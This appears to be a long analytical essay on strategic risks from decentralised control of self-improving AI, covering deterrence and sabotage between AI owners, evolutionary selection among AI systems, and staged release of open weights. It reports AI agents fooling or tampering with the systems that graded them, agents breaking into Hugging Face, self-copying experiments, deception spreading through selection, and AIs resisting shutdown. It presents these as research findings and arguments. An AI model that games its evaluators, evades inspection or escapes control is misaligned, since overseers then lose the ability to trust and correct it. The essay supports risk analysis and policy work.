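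However, most possible owners of self-improving AI, such as companies and hobbyists, have no nuclear weapons, so they could not threaten to destroy an attacker's cities. Even if Fearon is right that a disarming strike is infeasible, a government might wrongly believe that a rival was about to achieve one. Karl Mueller, who also wrote for the collection, stresses that such beliefs can lead to war even if they are false.

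*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that a country with sole access to superintelligence might be able to undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon finds it hard to discuss policy with people who can assume that AI will have any ability the laws of physics permit. He thinks AI is more likely to put biological and chemical weapons within reach of small groups than to let one great power defeat another. His argument is therefore reassuring if a few nuclear states own strong AI, but much less so if everyone does.

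### Can an owner prepare in secret?

An AI needs chips to improve itself very far and factories to build an army of robots. Hendrycks and Khoja note that developing frontier AI takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too big and hot to put underground easily. Nobody has built a factory that can copy all of itself, so Herd's hidden attacker would first have to buy a great deal of equipment from other people. A small owner would also start much too slowly to overtake a large laboratory by self-improvement alone.

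This makes it unlikely that a hobbyist could win the kind of secret race that Herd describes. A government or a large company would have a better chance, because it could hide the work in an ordinary-looking data centre. Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show whether its chips are being used to serve customers or design weapons.

Counting chips can also mislead. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost much less to develop than its American counterparts. DeepSeek attributed its success partly to better algorithms, which satellites cannot photograph. Arnold adds that more laboratories, and more sites per laboratory, make it harder for intelligence agencies to keep track.

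### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals could sabotage a dangerous AI project before it succeeds, and the fear of sabotage might persuade its owner not to start. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a strategy on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

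Under MAIM, if a country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as interfering with a training run. If that failed, they could escalate to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unconnected with AI. Starting small would give the country a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues also want countries to agree on inspections and to build data centres far from cities, so that attacking one would not kill many civilians.

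The clearest trigger they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs does AI research without human involvement. MAIM therefore differs from nuclear deterrence, which threatens to punish an attack after it happens. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that it is closer to the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. Since the aim is to stop the project, sabotage can work even if nobody knows who did it.

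One criticism is that sabotage would only slow a project down. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis notes that the computer worm Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of an AI model after an attack. In war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept going at a slower pace. Abecassis doubts that a delay would deter a country that hoped to dominate the world or feared that its rival would.

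Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is useful in itself. They want to hold back the most dangerous projects for some years, until countries can reach an agreement they can verify. Sabotage would also help keep either side from pulling far ahead if it slowed both about equally, but not if one side learned to protect its data centres first.

Timing is another difficulty. Abecassis warns that a threshold for attack as late as fully automated research leaves hardly any room for error, and that a country could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. AI already does a large and growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so there may be no clear moment when the threshold is crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give rivals months or years between the start of recursive self-improvement and superintelligence. They also argue that a threshold can deter without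 being exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be.

Abecassis would rather set the trigger much earlier, when someone makes advanced chips or gathers many chips in one place. Inspectors could check this more easily, but countries would have to give up many of the benefits of advanced AI for as long as the limit lasted.

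Arnold worries most about a mistake. A country might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and conclude that it was trying to build superintelligence. Suppose each rival project has a 1 per cent chance per year of being a real bid for superintelligence, and spies detect 90 per cent of the real bids but wrongly flag 5 per cent of the harmless projects. Only about 15 per cent of the alarms would be genuine, so a country that acted on every alarm would attack five or six harmless projects for each dangerous one.

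Governments do not have to act on every alarm. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. But if a government believed that waiting might mean permanent defeat, it would be more tempted to act on weak evidence. It would also know that its rival faced the same temptation.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such mistakes are likely, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that countries would spy on and sabotage one another anyway, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make this less chaotic. This is a fair defence of inspections but a weaker one of threatening sabotage, since a public threat might encourage governments to prepare attacks they otherwise wouldn't.

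Other researchers would rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China restrain themselves, reassure each other and become more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would concentrate on resilience and on ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. In the first-strike example, a country that becomes more resilient lowers the 60 per cent chance that an attack on it succeeds, and it can start without anyone else's agreement.

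### Would an agreement hold?

War is wasteful, so two rational owners should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon explained in 1995 why they may fail. Each side may hide its strength, or neither may be able to trust the other to keep its word later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would arise between AIs. Suppose a leader would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today and an 80 per cent chance next year. The follower could make concessions in exchange for peace, but the leader would be even more tempted to attack next year, so the concessions might do little to prevent war.

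Intent-alignment does not solve this, because an obedient AI will break a treaty if its owner orders it to. Two owners could build AIs that refuse to attack and let each other inspect them, but an owner who can modify an AI without anyone's permission can remove the refusal after the inspection. To make the refusal binding, the owners would have to give up some of their freedom to modify their AIs, for example by letting a shared monitoring system shut down chips that ran an unapproved program.

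Even then, checking would be difficult. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that civilian and military AI can be almost identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to be recognisably different, for instance by running on distinct hardware. Such a rule might reassure rivals about drones and missiles, but it would do little about a civilian research system that could design weapons on request.

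Whether owners want an agreement depends on what they think they would lose by racing. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that can develop AI at a normal pace or cut back on safety to go faster. Both tend to race if the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks. If the risks seem greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

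Root (2026) reached a similar result for the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the simplest version of Root's model, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes matters worse. When the model includes dangers to both countries, such as misuse and the spread of AI to others, they can become willing to cooperate against that spread. The two strongest owners may therefore find it easier to agree to keep AI from everyone else than to limit themselves.

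### Two owners, ten or thousands

The table below combines some of these considerations. It assumes that each owner has a 1 per cent chance of striking in a given year, that an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of disabling each rival separately, and that spies are as reliable as in the earlier example. All the figures are invented.

| Owners | Yearly chance that a rival strikes | Chance that an attacker disables every rival | False alarms for each owner |
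|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 per cent | 95 per cent | one in 20 years |
| 10 | 9 per cent | 63 per cent | one every two years or so |
| 1,000 | over 99.99 per cent | almost zero | about 50 a year |

Two owners can watch each other closely and will usually know whom to blame for an attack. But each has only one rival to defeat, so each is strongly tempted to strike if the other looks vulnerable. The chance that at least one owner strikes within ten years is 18 per cent. It would be lower if both had nuclear weapons that could survive an attack, and higher if they were already close to war over something else.

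With ten owners, the chance of a strike within a decade is 63 per cent, which fits Herd's view that a handful could coexist for a time but not indefinitely. While fighting one rival, an attacker would have to worry about the other eight, which might unite against it. There are about as many nuclear powers, and they have done much better than the 1 per cent rate implies. Ten AI owners might do as well if they could all retaliate, which ten companies could not.

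With thousands of comparably powerful owners, at least one will almost certainly attack. Most attackers could not defeat everyone else, so the most likely result is repeated attacks rather than a single winner, and any one attack might kill a great many people. Deterrence works badly on owners who have nothing to lose or whom nobody can identify. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence only between states, and want to keep the most dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists and other rogue actors.

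Thousands of owners could still coexist if a few states had much stronger AIs than most of the others, because those states could then find and stop a hidden build-up. The small owners would keep their AIs only as long as those states let them, and peace among the states would depend on the same calculations as peace among two or ten owners.

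## Does competition for resources favour self-improvement over control?

Even if the owners of strong AI were at peace, their AIs could still compete for chips, electricity and customers. An AI that pays for human oversight has less money left for extra copies and better successors than one that doesn't. If this difference persists, poorly controlled AIs could come to outnumber the rest, even if no person or AI planned it.

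### What natural selection needs

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some kinds of individual leave more offspring than others. These conditions don't require genes or even life. AI systems already meet them to some extent, because companies offer different models, new models inherit weights, code or training methods from old ones, and popular models run in far more copies. An AI doesn't have to copy itself to be reproduced. A company that starts a million copies of a model because customers like it has reproduced the model, much as a farmer reproduces a variety of wheat by sowing it.

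Whether an agent wants to improve itself is a separate question from whether self-improvers become common in a population. There might be 1,000 programming agents with no goal beyond their current job, ten of whose owners use a script to spend spare income on further training. If the training helps those ten agents win more contracts, and their owners use the money to start more copies, self-improvers will spread even though no agent aimed to improve. Conversely, an agent that tried hard to improve itself would leave no successors if its owner noticed and switched it off.

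The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known argument about the single agent in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more ability, more resources and no interruptions. He therefore expected advanced AIs to improve themselves, gather resources and protect themselves unless their designers took steps to prevent it. In his view, even a chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it could not win games while it was off.

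*Instrumental succession*, a paper from August 2026, accepts the general idea but notes that the argument assumes the AI already has some interest in its own survival, or a fixed goal from which to derive one. Nobody has identified how such dispositions would arise. The paper explains reported cases of AIs trying to preserve themselves as imitation of the people in their training data. Competition might explain how the dispositions arise, because it can make a behaviour common whether or not the behaviour serves anyone's goal.

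In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), published four years before Omohundro's paper, Bostrom imagined a whole population of minds that could copy themselves and compete for work. Some would spend part of their time on things that make life worth living, such as humour, love and art, while others would spend all of it on work and growth. The second group would multiply faster, and the result might be an enormously rich civilisation with nobody left to enjoy it. Bostrom thought that only a singleton could reliably steer evolution away from this outcome.

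Dan Hendrycks applied the idea to the AI industry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that companies and armies that let their AIs act with less supervision would move faster than their rivals, so AIs that were good at displacing people would spread. He compares such AIs to an invasive species, whereas the usual picture is of one dangerous system in a top laboratory. He adds that extreme power-seeking can lower an AI's fitness, because an agent that stole openly, for instance, would give everyone a reason to shut it down. On this view, some selection is certain, and the danger depends on how strong it is.

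### How a 1 per cent minority takes over

In a hypothetical market, two kinds of agent sell the same service. Supervised agents pay people to check their work, and their numbers grow by 8 per cent per generation. Reinvestors spend everything they earn on more copies and better successors, and their numbers grow by 20 per cent. The ratio of reinvestors to supervised agents therefore rises by a factor of 1.20/1.08, or about 1.11, each generation. If reinvestors start with a 1 per cent share, they become the majority once the ratio has risen 99-fold, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln(1.20/1.08), or about 44 generations.

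By then the number of supervised agents would also have grown about 30-fold, so someone who counted only those would see nothing wrong. If a company needed six months to produce each generation, the takeover would last 22 years, and people would have time to respond. If agents could copy themselves every day, it would last six weeks.

Hosts, the firms that rent out computers, could stop this by finding and removing reinvestors. Removing 10 per cent of them each generation cuts their growth factor from 1.20 to 1.08, which exactly cancels their advantage. But the removal rate has to average 10 per cent across all hosts. If hosts with 40 per cent of the world's capacity remove 20 per cent of their reinvestors and the others remove none, the average is only 8 per cent. Reinvestors then grow by 10.4 per cent each generation and still win, though it takes them about 210 generations. The strict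 hosts would have to remove 25 per cent to raise the average to 10 per cent.

That calculation assumes reinvestors spread evenly over all hosts every generation. If they stay with the host where they started, they decline by 4 per cent a generation on strict hosts and die out there, but take over the lenient hosts in 44 generations. A strict host can therefore protect its own machines if it can keep newcomers out. If reinvestors can move and they learn to avoid strict hosts, even a 25 per cent removal rate would not be enough.

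These rates are invented, and the direction of the result depends on the assumption that supervision costs more than it earns, which may be false. An agent that deletes its client's files loses the client, and a hospital might pay extra for an agent that a doctor has checked. If accidents and lost customers wiped out a tenth of the reinvestors each generation, the two kinds would grow equally fast without any inspectors. Competition threatens control most where an agent can profit from cutting corners before anyone notices, or where somebody else suffers the damage.

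### Programs that design their successors

In the growth example, reinvestors produce only reinvestors, but an AI that designs its own successor could produce something quite unlike itself in a single step. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) therefore replaces random mutation with an endlessly branching tree of possible programs. Each program proposes successors with certain probabilities, and people decide how much computing power to give them. This allocation is the program's fitness. A fitness of 2 means that each unit of computing power running the program in this generation becomes two units running its successors in the next.

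Over many generations, the success of a lineage matters more than the fitness of the program that started it. Let *Z*(*s*) be the computing power that a program's descendants hold after *s* generations, starting from one unit. *Z*(*s*) is the product of the lineage's average fitness in each generation. The lineage exponent is the typical long-run growth factor per generation, which is the value that *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) approaches as *s* grows.

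Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. After five generations it is smaller, at 4.4 units to B's 5.1, and its share then shrinks towards zero. Selection therefore favours programs that are good at designing programs that are themselves good designers, and a test of how well a program does its present job could miss this ability completely.

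Even if selection favours self-improvement, average fitness can still fall. Biologists often cite Ronald Fisher's 1930 theorem that average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean, but this holds only if offspring are just like their parents. In a population split equally between supervised agents and reinvestors, the average growth factor is 1.14, and selection raises it by 0.003 in one generation. If redesign also made each successor 1 per cent worse on average, the growth factor would instead fall by 0.008. In the extreme case, where every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, selection has no effect because there is never a better program to choose.

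Harris found a condition that prevents this decline. Every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and can only copy itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the average converges to the highest value that any program can reach or approach. This happens because locked copies never produce a less fit successor, while unlocked programs lose at least a share η of their offspring to the locked population. For example, if the highest fitness is 1.2 and η is 5 per cent, the unlocked population can grow by a factor of at most 1.14, while the best locked copies grow by a factor of almost 1.2.

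In the end, nearly every running program is a locked copy, one that no longer redesigns itself. Competition favours these copies because redesign is mostly a risk once there is little left to gain. Competition therefore doesn't always reward self-improvement, but this exception applies only at the end of the process, and a great deal of self-improvement could come first. If fitness has no upper limit, a new program can always appear that outgrows every locked copy so far. Large numbers of failed programs can then keep appearing too, even while average fitness reaches new highs.

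High fitness is good for people only if they reward the right qualities. In one version of the model, a program's fitness is the sum of its usefulness and its success at deceiving the people who judge it. If a program can reach the maximum of both at once, evolution with locked copies produces both. If it cannot, deception may crowd out usefulness. Suppose an honest program scores 1.0 for usefulness, while a deceptive one scores 0.8 for usefulness and 0.3 for deception. The deceptive program has the higher fitness, at 1.1. It can spread without any intention to deceive, as long as people respond to its behaviour by running more copies.

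Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human impressions. Programs would then have no reason to fool people, but they could still gain computing power by fooling the tests. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that in the OpenAI evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Rare failures would remain a problem even with a perfect test. If almost all programs converge to the best type but one in a million has a dangerous flaw, a population of ten million contains about ten dangerous programs.

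The model depends most on the assumption that people decide which programs get computing power, and decentralised control weakens that assumption. With many holders, a program's fitness is the average of the values they give it, weighted by their chips, so a program can spread by fooling only a few of them. Suppose holders with 90 per cent of the chips recognise a deceptive program and give it a fitness of 0.9, against 1 for an honest rival. If the remaining 10 per cent are fooled and give it 3, its average is 1.11 and it spreads. An agent that earned money and rented its own computers would not need anyone's approval. Harris also leaves out communication between AIs, alliances and any reaction by AIs to what people do.

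### Helping humans as insurance

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao model whether control can survive competition without anyone enforcing it. An AI gains no advantage over its rivals merely by making people better off. If people grew richer and bought more chips, every AI would benefit, including those that had done nothing to help. Helpfulness spreads only if people favour the helpful AIs in particular. Lo and Zhao think people have the best opportunity to do this after a disaster. Copies of an AI model share weights, software and data centres, so one failure can stop them all at once, and they may need people to restart them. Being helpful puts an AI at a small disadvantage in every normal generation, but gives it an advantage after a disaster if people restart the helpful copies first.

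In the model, each copy either helps humans, which uses a fraction *c* of its resources, or spends everything on replication. A disaster hits the whole lineage with probability *p* per generation. People then restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their help. The lineage may also be able to restore itself, and *a* is its capacity to do so divided by the capacity people provide. Finally, *r* is 2*s* − 1, which is 0 if people choose at random and 1 if they never make a mistake.

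Lo and Zhao work out which share of helpful copies, *f*, makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run:

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)*a*/*r*

A negative result means no copies should help, and a result above 1 means all should. The term *p*/*c* is the value of the insurance, which is high when disasters are common and helping takes little from the helper. The next term subtracts the help that self-directed copies get by mistake, and the last subtracts the protection that the lineage can provide for itself.

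If the chance of disaster is 5 per cent, helping reduces a copy's successors by 10 per cent, targeting is perfect and copies cannot repair themselves, a lineage does best when 50 per cent of its copies help. A lineage that never helped would disappear in the first disaster. If each copy normally leaves 1.5 successors before the reduction for helping, and each restored copy leaves one, a lineage in which every copy helped would grow by about 33 per cent per generation. If half the copies helped, it would grow by about 35 per cent, because helping would reduce its successors by half as much and the lineage would still survive a disaster.

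The best share falls quickly as targeting gets worse or the AI becomes more autonomous:

| Self-repair capacity relative to human help | Share that helps with perfect targeting | With 95 per cent accuracy | With 80 per cent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 per cent | 45 per cent | 18 per cent |
| One-fifth | 31 per cent | 24 per cent | 0 |
| Two-fifths | 12 per cent | 2.5 per cent | 0 |
| Three-fifths | 0 | 0 | 0 |

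An AI lineage can therefore lose its incentive to help humans before it becomes independent of them. It already does best by helping nobody when its capacity to repair itself is three-fifths of the human capacity.

A lineage can become more autonomous by spending resources on its own backups and spare computers instead of on helping people. In the example with 95 per cent accuracy, each unit of resources spent on helping yields nine units of restoration after a disaster. Selection favours helping if a unit spent on backups yields slightly less than nine, but favours backups alone if it yields slightly more, so a small technical improvement in backups could end all the help at once.

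The incentive can also fade even if technology doesn't change. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies after a disaster, the help available per copy halves each time the AI population doubles. A lineage in the table's second row would move to the third, and with 95 per cent accuracy its helpful share would drop from 24 per cent to 2.5 per cent. If the AIs can keep growing without human help, the helpful share eventually falls to zero and stays there. Otherwise, disasters will keep reducing their numbers, and the incentive may return.

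These results also depend on the copies in a lineage acting independently. If they all did the same thing in each generation, a lineage could not hedge by mixing helpful and self-directed copies, so selection would favour either always helping or never helping. With 95 per cent accuracy and the same costs as before, selection would favour helping only while self-repair capacity was below about 9 per cent of human help. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so the incentive to help may fade faster than the table shows.

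People could strengthen the incentive by also rewarding helpful AIs in normal times. If the expected extra reward makes up for the output lost by helping, selection favours a lineage in which every copy helps, however autonomous it is. With 95 per cent accuracy and a 10 per cent loss of output, a reward worth about 11 per cent of a copy's normal output would be enough. Supervision stops being a disadvantage in the growth example under the same condition.

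However, somebody has to check which AIs deserve the reward, and checking costs money while its benefits may go to everyone. Lo and Zhao show that if people who never check benefit as much as those who do, selection eliminates the checkers, and the AIs then stop helping. If the checkers keep part of the benefit, checking can survive, but only if enough people do it from the beginning. A sole controller would get the whole benefit of its own checks, whereas thousands of independent hosts would each be tempted to leave the checking to others. Lo and Zhao treat checking as a trait that people inherit, but companies can start or stop checking much faster than an inherited trait can spread or disappear.

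Punishing self-directed AIs can backfire if inspectors make mistakes. Lo and Zhao give an example with four kinds of agent. Compliant agents lose 10 per cent of their growth by helping people. Some self-directed agents give up 15 per cent to look compliant, others give up 20 per cent to avoid inspection, and the rest do neither. Inspectors misjudge one agent in ten. Compliant agents grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of the offspring of agents that fail inspection. Openly self-directed agents grow faster than compliant ones if the penalty is weaker, and fakers do if it is harsher, because compliant agents sometimes fail by mistake and fakers never fail.

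Good behaviour that depends on enforcement may not last long without it. If helping reduces an AI's reproduction by 5 per cent per generation and brings no advantage, the ratio of helpful to self-directed AIs falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value after 50 generations. This would take one human generation if AIs reproduce 50 times as fast as humans.

Even an incentive that lasts may be too weak to keep humans alive. If helpful and self-directed AI activity have equal and opposite effects on the human population, and AI becomes so abundant that nothing else affects that population much, more than half of all AI activity has to be helpful. The 31 per cent in the table would then be too little. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when disasters struck, humans prevailed in 52 per cent. But AIs that depend completely on people for repairs never drive humans to extinction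 in the model, because these AIs decline when humans do. Lo and Zhao stress that their thresholds are theoretical, since the real costs, disaster rates and effects on people are hard to estimate.

### Domesticated or feral?

People still control nearly all AI reproduction, so much depends on whether they keep that control. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, April 2026) distinguishes two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide which AIs reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In an "ecosystem" scenario, AIs reproduce in an open environment, and those best at getting themselves copied become common.

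Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels give Tierra as one example of an ecosystem. In this simulation from the early 1990s, small programs competed for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved that used other programs to reproduce, followed by parasites of the parasites. Tierra ran safely in isolation, but Müller and colleagues think some current AI research is moving towards the same conditions.

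They doubt that breeding will keep AI under control. Farmers have bred cows for milk, which does not make the cows better at escaping. AI companies breed for intelligence, which may make an AI better at deceiving its breeders and escaping from them. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that superior intelligence is not even necessary, since the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of much more intelligent animals.

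Müller and colleagues also warn that any imperfect method of controlling reproduction selects for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one self-copying agent in 10,000 can evade a method that destroys 99 per cent of the others each time hosts use it. Evaders would make up about 1 per cent of the survivors after one use and half after two. After three, the hosts would have destroyed nearly all the original agents, but their method would fail against 99 per cent of those left.

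The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks AI is domesticated and likely to stay so for some time. He and Simon Friederich had already argued against Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* that natural selection produces selfish creatures only under certain conditions. AI companies, customers and regulators select for obedient, helpful systems, which is the opposite of what a struggle for survival in the wild rewards. Boudry and Friederich agreed that superintelligent AIs could be very dangerous if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

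*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the longer version of Boudry's July 2026 reply to Müller and colleagues in PNAS, deals directly with decentralised control. Müller and colleagues had objected that where anyone can copy and modify open models, many users, hobbyists and competitors shape what spreads, which looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that it is still breeding when many people do it. Thousands of people with different tastes produced the many breeds of dog, and such variety makes it less likely that all AIs will evolve in one dangerous direction. A criminal who trains an AI to attack computers may do a lot of harm, but the harm comes from the criminal's aims, not from blind evolution.

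The comparison with dogs is reassuring only if breeders want different things. Owners of AI agents may disagree about tone, politics and specialist skills, but nearly all want agents that are cheap, fast and need little attention. Thousands of independent breeders could then unintentionally push in the same direction, as the reinvestors' owners do in the growth example. Boudry might still correctly call this human selection, but nobody would have chosen the overall result, and no breeder could reverse it alone.

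Boudry also disputes that intelligence makes AI harder to control, because chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to switch off. However, a chess program can only choose chess moves, whereas an agent with internet access can write software, spend money and rent computers. Boudry is right that ability does not automatically bring a desire to dominate, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need that desire to get past the barriers around them.

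Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, gave more weight to the difficulty of checking what breeders have produced. As AIs get more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cited experiments in which AIs copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by breaking into other computers. They accepted that these abilities had not evolved, but argued that they could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They wanted regulation before there was proof of the danger, because the worst outcome might be the collapse of society.

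In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answered that breeders judged animals by their appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He also rejected the appeal to precaution because caution can itself do harm, as when governments suspended a Covid vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. He doubted that current models deceive anyone for their own benefit, because a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds.

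That last claim is too strong. Boudry is right that a single conversation rarely affects how many copies of a model will run. But if users prefer a model that flatters them or hides its mistakes, its developer will run more copies and may train the next model in the same way. This is the kind of selection Harris describes, and it can work through millions of customer decisions without the model having any interests. Boudry's view has some support, since developers usually retrain a model when they catch it deceiving people. This selects against deception that developers can detect, but deception they miss can still spread.

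Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating agents and expect feral ones to be very hard to eradicate, but they disagree about how close the danger is and how bad it would be. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and thinks obedient AIs would help hunt down the feral ones. The fact that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts is less reassuring than it seems, because a parasite needs its host alive, whereas an AI that could maintain its own computers might not need people at all. Lo and Zhao's model also separates AIs that need people from those that do not.

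Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until somebody makes it measurable. One possible measure, taken from the study of epidemics, is the average number of new copies that an escaped agent makes before someone shuts it down. If the figure is 0.9, each escape leads on average to about ten agents, including the first, before the lineage dies out. If it is 1.1, the lineage may grow indefinitely.

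Decentralised control could raise both the number of escapes and the number of copies each escaped agent makes. If 10,000 holders each had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of losing an agent, about ten would escape every year. These escapes would be only a nuisance as long as each escaped agent made fewer than one copy on average. Above that threshold, a single escape could be enough to start a growing population, and many independent hosts with different rules would give the agent more places to survive. Boudry notes that the agents in today's self-improvement experiments do not reproduce on their own in the wild, and even self-copying in a laboratory leaves out much of what a lineage would need to persist.

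### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

Omohundro expected capable AIs to improve themselves because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many would have good reason not to. An AI that builds a more capable successor faces the same danger as people who build an AI more capable than themselves. (Salib, a law professor, uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how such systems would act.)

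In Salib's example, an AI whose goal is to make paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it. The steel collector soon starts to dismantle the paper-clip AI's hardware, and destroys the paper-clip AI when it resists. Giving the new AI the same goal may not help. If the original gets credit only for paper clips it makes itself, a successor with an exact copy of that goal will value only its own paper clips, and the two will compete for steel. Salib thinks an AI would face similar problems even if it rewrote its own code instead of building a separate system.

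Whether an AI avoids self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and ensuring that a successor shares its goals. An AI that can improve itself before it can recognise the danger may do so recklessly, while one that has solved alignment can improve itself safely, at least from its own point of view. Salib expects most AIs to fall between these cases. People can already recognise the danger but do not know how to remove it, so an AI of roughly human ability should be in the same position. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

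There is little sign of such a pause so far. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's AI research and development, and much of that work goes into better models. This is only weak evidence against Salib's argument, because Claude works on tasks that people give it and may lack lasting goals that a successor could threaten. But it does show that whether an AI helps build its successor depends on more than the AI's own interests, if it has any.

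Competition between AIs could override their caution. If each of 100 independent AIs had a 95 per cent chance of refusing to improve itself, the chance that all of them refused would be 0.6 per cent. At least one would almost certainly improve itself, and the others would then face a more capable rival. Salib accepts that AIs might get into an arms race that none of them wanted, as people arguably have, but he cites work in algorithmic game theory which suggests that AIs could cooperate to avoid one more easily than people can. That seems most plausible for a few AIs that can inspect one another. Like a treaty between owners, such cooperation would do little good if the owners could alter their AIs afterwards.

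Owners would also select against AIs that are reluctant to help build their successors. A company whose AI refused to work on the next model could retrain it or buy a rival's, and would run fewer copies of an AI that kept refusing. Refusing would therefore protect an AI from being replaced only if its owner were willing to fall behind competitors.

Selection also favours lineages that multiply, even if successors destroy the AIs that made them. If a reinvestor's successor destroys it and then makes a hundred copies of itself, the original has lost everything Salib expects it to care about, but its lineage has grown. The danger he describes would therefore do little to stop reckless AIs from spreading, though failed redesigns would do more. If a tenth of the reinvestors each generation produced successors that failed to work or did enough damage that people shut down the whole lineage, their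 growth would fall from 20 per cent to 8 per cent, and caution would no longer put an AI at a disadvantage.

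## What lies between one controller and none?

Governments can restrict some powers over strong AI and leave others open to anybody. They could let anybody use strong AI but allow only a few companies to hold the weights, or let anybody hold the weights but allow only inspected data centres to train a successor. Most proposals under discussion in late 2026 split control in some such way. The dangers each proposal reduces depend on which powers it keeps in few hands.

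### Publishing the weights later

Closed developers already split control in the most familiar way, by offering the model as a service and keeping the weights. This protects people from terrorists and careless hobbyists much better than from the developers themselves.

A developer can also publish the weights after a delay. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published a small version in February and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse in the meantime. A delay helps more if defenders use the time, as Anthropic's partners did in Project Glasswing.

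Moonshot has made the delay a rule. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company aims not to publish weights that would take AI hacking ability beyond what existing models can do. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) adds that Moonshot considers its newest model weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months.

Such a rule limits how closely open models follow closed ones, but not how dangerous they become. If a closed model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, the rule would allow an open model to do the same three months later. OpenAI made a similar comparison before it published its open model gpt-oss in 2025. It trained the model to do harmful tasks and concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight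 models ever be safe?* that the danger this standard allows can rise with each release. If every release may be 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, ten releases that meet the standard can make the danger about 2.6 times as great.

A stricter rule would allow publication only once defences were ready. Developers might have to wait until maintainers had fixed most of the serious flaws that a model could find in common software, or until governments had stockpiled enough respirators. This would address the danger directly, but at the current pace of software repairs it could delay publication for years.

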